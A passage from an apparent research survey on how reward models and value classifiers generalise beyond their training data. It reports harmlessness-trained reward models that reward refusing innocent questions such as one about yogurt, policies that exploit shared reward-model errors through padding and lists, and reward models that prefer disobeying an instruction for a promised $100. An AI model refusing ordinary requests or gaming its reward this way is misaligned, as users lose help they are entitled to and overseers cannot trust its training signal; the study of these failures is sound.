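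Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold *k*, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a true margin of *k* or more, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(*k*²λ). The bound assumes that the true score is among the functions the model can learn. Halving λ doubles the penalty, and when λ is zero the bound guarantees nothing.

In simulations with 16 items and a known true score, low connectivity reliably coincided with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. We would expect this from the bound, since λ describes the worst pair of functions, which may not include the true score. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the true margins were large.

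The team then used real preference data. They froze the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a separate linear head on its embeddings for each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each. They tested every head on the same prompts and responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions.

| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
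|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize comparisons about safety. Heads trained on them had larger margins than the SHP head but lower connectivity to the test, and they were less accurate. The UltraFeedback head also had larger margins and lower connectivity than the SHP head, but it was more accurate.

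This result supports Pukdee and colleagues' theory, as they say, but only modestly. The experiment has just four datasets and two quantities to explain the differences between them, and both quantities put the two safety datasets in the wrong order (though their accuracies are too close to separate clearly). The table reports margins in the learned scores, whereas the theory concerns margins in the true scores. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the test labels, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model. The experiment does show that the choice of comparisons can shift accuracy by eight points even when every head uses the same features, and that a head trained mostly on other kinds of comparison still ranked about three-quarters of these pairs correctly.

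All of this assumes that some score function fits people's preferences, but none does if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the Bradley-Terry approximation that is closest on average over the pairs people compared. Comparing different pairs can therefore produce a different reward even if nobody's preferences change. In a simulation of preferences that no score could fit, the average error in predicted probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points for preferences that a score could fit.

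### Reward models that agree until a policy optimizes against them

If human comparisons don't settle how a reward should extend, two reward models trained on the same data should agree on familiar responses and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Within each size, the copies differed only in the random seed that set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

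On held-out data like the training data, the 25 reward models performed almost equally well. The largest ones judged summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one model chose the best of several responses, the others rated its choice lower than it did, and those from a different pretraining run rated it much lower. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Using larger models did not eliminate this disagreement. The reward models disagreed even more when ranking the outputs of policies trained by reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

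All the reward models had the same fine-tuning data and procedure, so the extra disagreement between runs must come from pretraining. Reward models that share a pretraining run tend to overrate the same responses.

One remedy is an *ensemble*, which scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. The prompt-only constant is harmless in a single reward model, but if each member of an ensemble has its own constant, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. The team therefore added a small penalty during training that pulled the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. They combined five reward models at a time, either from five pretraining runs or from one. Using the largest models and best-of-*n* on summaries, they had an automated judge compare the chosen summary with one from the starting policy. The judge preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the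 time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble from five.

That judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, a prompted language model that had not seen those preferences, also favored ensembles but found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse.

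The ensembles did not fix errors that all their members made. The team looked at the policies' outputs and found several:

- Assistants trained for helpfulness wrote lists in roughly half their answers. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source.
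- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

These are changes in policies, but they appeared with both the ensemble and its individual members, which suggests that the reward models shared a preference.

The toy formula shows how this can happen. The score was *x* − *c*·max(0, *x* − 3), and training on short answers never changes *c*. Suppose five networks start with *c* at −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. They give identical scores to every answer up to 300 words. For a 600-word answer, they give 7.2, 6.6, 6, 5.4 and 4.8, with an average of 6. Subtracting their standard deviation, a cautious rule that Eisenstein and colleagues also tried, still leaves about 5. The 300-word answer gets only 3, so the ensemble picks the padded one, whose true quality is 0. The networks' scores for the long answer differ a little, but even the highest *c* among them, 0.4, is far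 below the true value of 2.

Later work has supported both halves of this result. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from the same foundation on the same data and scored the same responses with each. On four categories of a standard benchmark, the average variance between models was above 4, a typical spread of about two points, which constant offsets could not explain. A two-point gap is enough to turn a 50% preference into an 88% one, so even models with a common foundation can disagree substantially. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy optimized against its average approaches the one that is optimal for the members' mean reward. This is the policy developers want if the members' errors are independent and average out to zero, but the policy inherits any bias the members share,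 no matter how many are added.

### Is there a correct extension to find?

So far, we have treated comparisons as incomplete records of a standard that people already hold. But people themselves may not have settled how a concept applies to a new case. If they haven't, no set of labels could reveal the right answer.

A concept is usually based on several features that occur together. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on this problem at the company Aligned AI, uses the term *model splintering* for when those features stop occurring together and the concept no longer clearly applies. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the concept to such cases, and *value extrapolation* is the same task for concepts that goals or rewards depend on.

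In the AI safety podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, from AXRP, Armstrong stresses that some breaks in a concept leave more open than others. A car in a new color is still a car, but the older concept of temperature can be extended in at least two ways, to the physicist's quantity or to the sensation of warmth, and neither is uniquely correct. Armstrong doubts that human values are fragments of one hidden function that could be recovered. On this view, the aim is to find an extension within an acceptable range. This is a weaker requirement than in the toy case, where true quality has a definite value at every length.

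In one of Armstrong's worked examples, an AI learns a reward from labelled pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" printed on it, and every unsmiling face has "sad". The AI later gains the ability to change the printed word, so it can produce unsmiling faces marked "happy". The original labels fit a reward for smiles and a reward for the word equally well. Armstrong proposes that the system should detect this ambiguity and construct both candidate rewards, instead of continuing with whichever one training produced.

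In a simpler example, each image has one handwritten digit above another, and the digits are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any single curve of either digit would also be enough to classify the images, so hundreds of rules are possible. If the system then sees many unlabelled images of a zero over a one, the useful candidate rules are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If it sees digits with their left and right halves exchanged, the useful candidates are different. Unlabelled data can show which features vary separately, but not which of them people care about. For a reward model, the policy's own outputs could serve as this unlabelled data, since they might include tidy lists of bad advice.

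### Choosing cautiously, or asking

Once a system has several candidates, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, so that doing very well on one cannot make up for doing terribly on another. One way is to add the logarithms of the scores. In the toy case, "longer is better" gives a 600-word answer 6 and "complete but concise" gives it 0, while both give a 300-word answer 3. If the scores are simply added, both answers total 6. Adding logarithms rules out the 600-word answer, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and ranks 300 words above every other length.

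The cautious rule's choice depends on where each score's zero is, and comparisons don't determine that. Adding 10 to every "complete but concise" score doesn't change how that score ranks the answers, but it makes the cautious rule prefer the 600-word answer to the 300-word one (6 × 10 is more than 3 × 13). For the rule to be cautious, someone must first decide what counts as a terrible score. Armstrong calls the conservative mixture a placeholder for a fuller method.

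Asking people is more direct. If a labeller prefers a 300-word answer to a 600-word one, that label is about 20 times as likely under "complete but concise" as under "longer is better". A second such label raises the ratio to about 400. The ratios are this large because the system chose a question for which its candidate rules predict different answers. The method works only if one of those rules is roughly right and people have a stable answer.

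Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, raised a problem with the list of candidates. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. The evidence also fits wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Past that length the two candidates are exact opposites, so no cautious mixture can satisfy both. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore a reversal unless the person's behavior suggests it, just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse next Tuesday.

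That seems right for bank balances, but it is less reassuring for reward models. In the toy case, the true rule changes direction outside the data, so a system that ignored unsupported reversals would keep "longer is better". To learn the true rule, it would need a hint from elsewhere, such as complaints about padding in its pretraining text. A preference for simple continuations would also have to come from something other than the comparisons.

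Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work or must fail, and that it will take experiments to find out. His team had generated candidates for image classifiers with fairly ordinary gradient descent. That is encouraging, but it is far from showing that the approach works for concepts like helpfulness or harm.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that the approach can be made to work in a system that learns its own concepts. He is fairly hopeful about detecting when a concept has started to break down, for instance because learned assessments of the same plan diverge. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are a reason to be less hopeful, at least when the detector is an ensemble, because the ensemble members agreed on the lists and the padded summaries.

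Byrnes worries mainly about what the system should do when it is unsure. It could refuse to act, but a system that learns about the world will meet unclear cases constantly. If it refuses too often, its developers will reduce its caution until it becomes useful, and nothing ensures that the remaining caution is enough. Alternatively, a separate monitor could stop the system and ask a person. That works for an image classifier, because the person can look at the puzzling picture. But a more capable system may be unsure about a plan that exists only as billions of internal numbers, and no simple procedure turns those into a question a person could answer.

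If asking were one of the system's goals and it used all its abilities to ask, it might explain itself better. But "ask when unsure" is also a learned concept with unclear cases, such as when the supervisor may be drunk or confused, or when the system's wording may favor one answer. Extending that concept correctly is the original problem again, now without an independent mechanism to catch mistakes. Byrnes leans toward thinking such a system would not correct its own drift, but he considers the question open.

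## Do reward models and value classifiers judge unfamiliar material correctly?

In tests on shifted data so far, reward models have often done well on material that looks nothing like their training data, but some have done badly on very ordinary questions.

### From Python to American history

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran an early and unusually broad set of these tests. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a training dataset with a test dataset. In every example, the reward model must pick which of two responses follows an instruction better. The shifts fall into eight categories. Six drastically change something such as the subject, difficulty or language, without targeting a particular mistake. The other two test whether the model makes specific mistakes, either preferring responses that sound human over ones that follow the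 instruction or relying on a shortcut.

The main model was LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned on about 650 examples at a time with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one of the drastic shifts, it learned to judge Python programs and was then tested on pairs of answers about US history, where it got more than 80% right. After training on easy visual-pattern puzzles, it got 75% of much harder ones right.

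The results were different for the traps. One trap, in simplified form, is an instruction to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, followed by a statement that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The right answer is "dog" and the wrong one is "DOG". The table shows how models trained on unrelated subjects scored on this trap and four others, and the scores LLaMA-30B could reach when its training included examples like those in the test. Guessing would score 50%.

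| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy when trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 100% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Pattern puzzles | Riddles with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | One test of sycophancy | 94% | 97% |

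The last column suggests that LLaMA-30B could tell the responses apart. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned to recognize a persona common in internet text, not to judge instruction-following. The persona is roughly a helpful and agreeable person, who would presumably take the $100.

Part of the evidence comes from comparing the reward model with a rule that needs no training, which picks the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability per token. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model tended to do well where this rule did well (a correlation of 0.7). It agreed with the rule more often (70% of the time) than it picked the correct response (66%).

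It isn't clear why reward models rely on probability. If it were an ordinary shortcut, a reward model should rely on it more when it works well in the training data, but that correlation was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning picks up whatever features are prominent in pretraining text, though they call their evidence for this weak. Increasing model size from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters improved accuracy on the drastic shifts but not on the traps.

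### Reading the answer from internal states

Clymer and colleagues then picked 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark and tried other training methods. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which leaves the language model unchanged. It averages the model's internal states over good responses and over bad ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. It then ranks new responses by how far they lie along that direction.

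Mass Mean Shift's gain over the untrained rule was 12% of the accuracy the model was capable of. LoRA's gain was 4%, and a method that did as well as training for each test would have gained 48%. But LoRA was more accurate on familiar data, at 94% compared with 86% for Mass Mean Shift.

Most of the lead came from one shift, which closely resembles the toy case. The better response was always shorter in the training pairs and always longer in the test pairs. Mass Mean Shift gained 63% there, while LoRA gained nothing. But a random direction gained 52%, because the untrained rule was wrong on almost every pair, so even guessing did better. Mass Mean Shift therefore did well there mainly because it didn't learn the length shortcut. On 6 of the 15 shifts, it performed at or below chance.

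Changing a few training examples sometimes helped far more. On a test of sycophancy, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples like those in the test raised accuracy dramatically. A preference for short responses was harder to remove. LLaMA-30B kept it even when a tenth of its training pairs favored long responses, perhaps because it memorized those pairs before it learned to stop relying on length.

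### Moving between preference datasets

GENIES dates from 2023, ChatGPT wrote much of its data, and 650 examples is a tiny training set. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and six preference datasets of the sort developers train on, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. Each dataset has about 8,000 to 115,000 training pairs.

Their main interest is *weak-to-strong* training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. For each dataset, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on half of the pairs and had it label the other half. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those labels and, for comparison, another on the dataset's original labels. They tested every model on its own dataset and, with no further training, on the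 other two datasets in the same category. They repeated this with Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

These are the accuracies of the large Llama models on the helpfulness datasets, in percent. (The last column is for a remedy called ANCHOR.)

| Tested on | Trained on | Original labels | Weak labels | Weak labels and ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
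| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 68.9 | 66.3 |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 64.7 | 62.7 | 66.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 77.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 71.5 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

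The worst case was a model trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3, which scored 75.7% on that dataset but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely above chance. Accuracy fell much less in most transfers. Averaged over both model families and all six datasets, models trained on a different dataset with its original labels scored 5.2 points lower than models trained directly on the test dataset. Using weak labels lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from the change of dataset and would remain even if the weak labels were perfect.

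Some of that loss may come from differences in labelling rather than a failure to extend a concept. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback, while people judged those in HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, and the instructions they followed differed. In Zhao's terms, moving between these datasets combines covariate shift with concept shift. A model that had learned HelpSteer3's standard perfectly would still lose points wherever another dataset's labellers disagreed with that standard. Le and colleagues say their design can't separate these causes.

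Reward models do not always score lower on a dataset they weren't trained on. On the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a Llama model trained on the dataset's original labels scored 89.3%, while one trained on a different dataset, RAIL, scored 96.5%. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. On this test, the quality of the training comparisons seems to have mattered more than whether they came from the same source as the test.

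### What ANCHOR restores

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls a model's internal states toward features peculiar to that dataset and away from broadly useful ones learned in pretraining. To limit this drift, ANCHOR runs a frozen copy of the original model on the same text during training and adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the two models' final-layer states on the response.

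In the worst case above, ANCHOR raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the accuracy reached with the original labels. On average, it cut the extra accuracy lost to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2, but the larger loss from changing datasets remained. ANCHOR failed in one case, where a Qwen model that moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful scored 56.8%, lower than its weak teacher.

Some evidence suggests that drift is to blame. On two standard similarity measures, ordinary weak-to-strong training generally moved the states further from the original model than ANCHOR did. But the strongest penalty, which kept the states closest, gave lower accuracy than a penalty a hundred times weaker, so some movement is useful.

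In a second check, the team froze the models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear probe to their states, using HelpSteer3's original labels. The probe was more accurate with ANCHOR than without it, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful, and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. If training without ANCHOR had replaced general features with ones specific to HelpSteer3, ANCHOR should have improved the probe little on HelpSteer3. Training on weak labels seems instead to have made preference information harder to read in general. Stopping training early and penalizing changes to the weights also helped somewhat, and the penalty beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback. The benefit may therefore come from restraining training in any of several ways.

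### Four correct answers, one request

In most preference data, one response is better than the other for almost anyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the better response depends on the details of the request. For each of 1,097 cases, language models wrote four responses to the same prompt, varying features such as formality, length and technicality. The models then wrote four prompts that were more specific, each suited to only one of the responses. In a case about armed robbery, the right response to one prompt is a precise legal definition, and the right response to another is an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

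Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would therefore get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of the four 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the 24 models tested on pairs, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a general language model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the responses, was the most accurate at picking the best of four, at 49.27%, followed closely by Skywork at 49.16%.

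These scores show that the models respond to the request, though unreliably. If Skywork's errors on pairs were independent, it would rank the correct response above all three alternatives 0.7³ = 34% of the time. It did so 49% of the time, so its errors cluster in certain cases.

Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and counted how often a model kept exactly the same ranking. Skywork kept its ranking 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%. But a model can be consistent without being accurate. A model that ignored the prompt would always keep the same ranking, and two models that were right on only about 55% of the pairs kept theirs 56% and 59% of the time.

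RMGAP's prompts state what the user wants, so a reward model doesn't have to know anyone's tastes, although Zhou and Li present the benchmark as a test of adaptation to people's differing preferences. Choosing the legal definition for someone who asked for one is ordinary helpfulness applied to an unusually specific request. Like the $100 trap, RMGAP tests whether the score depends on the instruction or on how good the response looks in general.

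The stakes are much lower, however. In mathematics and code, where Zhou and Li verified that the answers were correct, a wrong choice gives the user a correct answer in the wrong style. Skywork's accuracy was lowest in these subjects, at 65.9%, probably because a proof leaves less room for style, so the four responses are harder to tell apart. Zhou and Li also excluded refusals. A score of 70% therefore shows that reward models often fail to pick the response that a particular user asked for, but it is little evidence about whether they can recognize a false or dangerous answer.

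### Classifiers of right and wrong

An earlier test of value classifiers is ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, with more than 130,000 short texts and moral judgements attached to them. In one part, the classifier must label everyday actions as clearly wrong or not. This part has an ordinary test set and a hard one, which the team made by *adversarial filtering*, a method that removes examples other trained models classify easily, so that surface cues are less useful on the rest. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large, a language model of the time, labelled about 90% of the ordinary examples correctly, but only about 63% of the hard ones.

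That drop probably exaggerates the problem. Any classifier will score lower on examples chosen because similar classifiers got them wrong, and the filter tends to keep mislabelled examples. Still, the score of a classifier that had learned the concept well should have fallen less. The ordinary score seems to have depended partly on cues that the filter removed.

Delphi, a system the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, judged some unfamiliar moral questions correctly and others badly. It learned from about 1.7 million moral judgements and answers free-form questions. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that killing a bear to please your child is wrong. A list of bad words could not separate these three cases. Yet users soon found that Delphi would approve of genocide if the question added that this would make everybody happy. The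 added phrase, which usually accompanies acceptable actions, outweighed the action itself.

### A refusal to discuss yogurt

Recent reward models for harmlessness have erred in the other direction. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained policies to balance harmlessness against helpfulness in whatever proportion the user requests. One of their harmlessness scores came from a reward model built on GPT-2 large, an older language model, and trained on the harmlessness half of the HH-RLHF dataset. When the requested balance heavily favored harmlessness, the policies refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt.

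A policy can give faulty refusals for many reasons, but Lee and colleagues could trace these refusals to the reward model because it gave them high scores. A second harmlessness model, which was not used in the training, penalized the same refusals.

The likely cause is the training data. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF comes largely from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. A refusal is usually a good response there, so "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests" fit most of the labels about equally well. The two rules give different results for a question about yogurt, just as the rules in the toy case do for a 600-word answer. Lee and colleagues did not see the problem on BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts really are harmful.

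Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found the same pattern as in the yogurt anecdote on a larger scale in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models, built from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models, on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, or both. One test, XSTest, mixes requests that deserve a refusal with safe ones that merely sound dangerous. The harmlessness models preferred the right response 98.7% of the time on requests that deserved a refusal and 5.8% of the time on safe ones, close to the 100% and 0% that a rule of always preferring the refusal would score.

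The harmlessness models also did well on one kind of test outside their specialty. In the adversarial parts of LLMBar, a benchmark for instruction-following, the wrong response in each pair looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked. The harmlessness models got 64% to 74% of these pairs right, while the helpfulness models got 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses.

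Their other results suggest that the harmlessness models may simply prefer whichever response is less forthcoming. This would explain why they choose correctly when the more eager response is a trap, but it would make them choose wrongly otherwise. On the easier pairs of AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary helpfulness, the harmlessness models scored 18% and the helpfulness models 87%. The two groups' scores are close to mirror images on both benchmarks.

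Lee and colleagues' reward models fit this explanation too. On HH-RLHF, their harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked two responses in the same order only 26% of the time, whereas unrelated scores would agree about half the time. The figure was the same on BeaverTails, where the two goals are expected to conflict. The harmlessness model apparently penalized helpful answers about as strongly on HH-RLHF, where many of the questions are innocent, as on BeaverTails.

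Training on more varied comparisons partly fixes this problem. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models, which learned from both halves, correctly judged 68% of the safe XSTest pairs that at least one of the specialized models had judged correctly. These models are all small by current standards, and larger ones with broader training data may avoid the problem entirely.

### Unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar combinations

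Reward models handle many changes of subject, difficulty and source fairly well. For example, LLaMA-30B generalized from Python to history, and moving between preference datasets typically lowers accuracy by a few points. Reward models do much worse when features that occurred together in training no longer do, such as obeying instructions and sounding natural, or refusing and avoiding harm.

This pattern doesn't match the simplest version of local fit, which predicts that accuracy falls as material looks less like the training data. By any everyday standard, history differs more from Python than a question about yogurt differs from other questions people ask a chatbot. The pattern matches concept-like extension even less, because a reward model that tracked harm would have no reason to prefer that a chatbot not answer a question about yogurt.

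The mixed view fits better. If it is right, a model that fails a trap already represents what it needs, so a little well-chosen data should correct the score. Six examples corrected one kind of sycophancy, and LLaMA-30B could reach 92% or more on all five traps in the table. But LoRA changes more than the reward head, and Clymer and colleagues accept that a few hundred examples might teach a model something new. The length shortcut also took much longer to correct than the mixed view predicts.

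Local fit is also defensible if distance is measured between the model's internal states. Python and history may then be close together, because the same few features separate good answers from bad in both. The $100 trap may be far from either, because it depends on a difference that the training pairs never contained. The two hypotheses then predict much the same accuracies on shifted data. They still differ on whether the feature needed for the right answer was already present in the model's internal state before it was trained on the trap.

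## Which features do reward models memorize, and which do they overextend?

A reward model can rank a pair correctly because it learned a rule that covers the pair, or because it memorized the pair's label in training. Its training accuracy is the same either way, but only the rule helps with new text. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) separated the two cases in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by training the same reward model many times, sometimes with a given pair and sometimes without it.

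### With the pair and without it

Their measure is *counterfactual memorization*:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair held out}\,]$$

Here *p* is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the response the person preferred. For each dataset, the team trained 25 reward models on different subsets, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. Three invented pairs show how the measure behaves.

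| Preferred response | Average *p*, 20 models that trained on the pair | Average *p*, 5 models that did not | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer, over a thin one | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| A one-word answer, over a long one | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| One side of a political dispute, over the other | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

The first and third pairs have the same CM, but models can rank the first correctly without having seen it and can hardly rank the third even after training on it. Because CM doesn't distinguish these cases, Verhoeven and colleagues analyze the two averages separately as well as their difference. The second pair has a high CM because models favor the wrong response unless they were trained on it.

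Because *p* is a probability, a pair can count as partly memorized even if every model ranks it correctly. If training on a pair widens the score gap from one point to three, *p* rises from 0.73 to 0.95, and CM is 0.22.

The team made the reward models by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with LoRA. One dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated responses from 21 chatbots on a scale of 1 to 100. The other, Community, has 137,000 pairs from people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses by a single chatbot. The team held out all of a person's pairs together, so a model could not learn that person's tastes from the training data.

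The team then annotated every response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it did what the user asked. They added facts from the datasets, including which chatbot wrote each response. They trained a small network to predict the averages from the differences between paired responses, and used Shapley values, a standard method, to divide each prediction among the features. In PRISM, the features explained 56% of the variance in *p* for pairs in the training data and 52% for held-out pairs. In Community, the features explained 63% and 38%, respectively.

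The experiment probably shows more memorization than an ordinary reward model would have, because the team made three passes through the data in order to study it. Accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after the first pass, and by the end of the third it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. Using LoRA may have had the opposite effect, since it tends to memorize less than full fine-tuning. A check on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results, with slightly more memorization and almost no improvement on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

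### Memory spent on easy pairs

In PRISM, models that trained on a pair of responses had a higher *p* the further apart a person rated the two. For models that did not train on the pair, the rating gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. So training on a pair raises *p* most when the person found the choice easy. Verhoeven and colleagues call this memorization misallocated, because they think models should use general rules for obvious pairs and save memorization for subtle or disputed ones.

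They attribute the pattern to the Bradley-Terry loss, which never reaches zero. Widening a correct gap from one point to six lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.002, so a model can still reduce its loss on pairs it already ranks correctly. Widening the gap is safe on an obvious pair because few similar pairs have the opposite label. If 95% of people agree about some kind of pair, the best gap is 2.9 points, which gives an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for no gap. If people split evenly over responses the model cannot tell apart, the best gap is zero and the average loss stays at 0.69. A three-point gap in either direction would raise it to about 1.5.

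This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The loss gradient is about twenty times larger for a pair the model ranks wrongly by three points than for one it ranks correctly by three points, which should favor memorizing the difficult pairs. And if easy pairs resemble each other, learning some of them should help with others, but held-out pairs barely benefited.

Part of the pattern may come from the experiment. For PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues added a term to the loss, borrowed from the Llama 2 project, that is meant to widen the gap between responses that people rated far apart. A model gets this information only for the pairs it trains on, which would produce this difference between trained and held-out pairs. The pattern also appeared with Community, which has no such ratings and whose loss did not include the term. But it may have another cause there, because the substitute for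 a rating gap was how much people agreed about the same responses, and no reward model can fit identical pairs with opposite labels. The team says the role of the loss needs more study.

### Which chatbot wrote it, and who was asked

In PRISM, the chatbot's identity influenced memorization most. The reward models were not given its name, but they could recognize its style, and they ranked the 21 chatbots in nearly the same order as people did. When a person preferred a less popular chatbot's response, *p* fell moderately if the pair was in the training data and sharply if it was not. The models had apparently learned which chatbots people like and memorized the exceptions.

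A chatbot's style is a good clue to the quality of its answers, since some chatbots do give better answers. But a reward model that relies on this shortcut will mark down a correct answer written in the style of a weak chatbot, and it will look more accurate than it is on any benchmark that compares the same chatbots as its training data.

Community has no such cue, because one chatbot wrote every response. There, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people who had not studied beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, aimed at less educated people, so the team regards the result as another artifact of how the dataset was built. Because education and recruitment wave almost coincide in the data, another explanation is that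 these people may want different things from a chatbot. In that case, the reward models failed to extend to a real group of users.

### Length and compliance

Unlike the rating gap, features of length and complexity in PRISM had more than twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on training pairs. A longer preferred response raised *p* and a shorter one lowered it, roughly in proportion to the difference in length. Doing what the user asked had a similar effect, but the models had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal.

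The reward models apply "longer is better" to every new pair, which Verhoeven and colleagues call overgeneralization. The models memorized the exceptions to this rule in the training pairs, so anyone who checked only those pairs would underestimate how much the scores depend on length.

A sparse autoencoder led to the same conclusion without using the 84 features. The team trained it on the difference between the underlying language model's internal states for the two responses, then looked for features typical of different kinds of pair. In PRISM, the pairs that models ranked correctly only after training on them tended to have very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word. The pairs they ranked correctly either way had long, neutral preferred responses that did everything the user asked. Community showed no such clear contrast. Its responses with more tokens did somewhat better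 on held-out pairs, but those with longer sentences did worse, so the evidence for a simple length rule comes mainly from PRISM.

These results don't show that the rule is wrong in any particular case. Each pair's label is one person's choice, and people sometimes choose oddly. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted what most people want would have to memorize the odd choices to fit them. Some preference for length is also legitimate, since people often favor more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out.

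To show that a cue misleads a reward model, researchers have to vary the cue separately from quality and ask people to judge the results. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for several cues. The preference models it tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with 50% for random guessing. The study traced the cues to the training data of widely used reward models. RM-Bench also controls for style and, according to *SteerRM* (2026), found that many reward models perform close to chance on the hard comparisons.

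### How much a dataset changes a reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, both built on a 435-million-parameter version of DeBERTa. The earlier model had trained on three datasets, and the later one had trained on those and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone.

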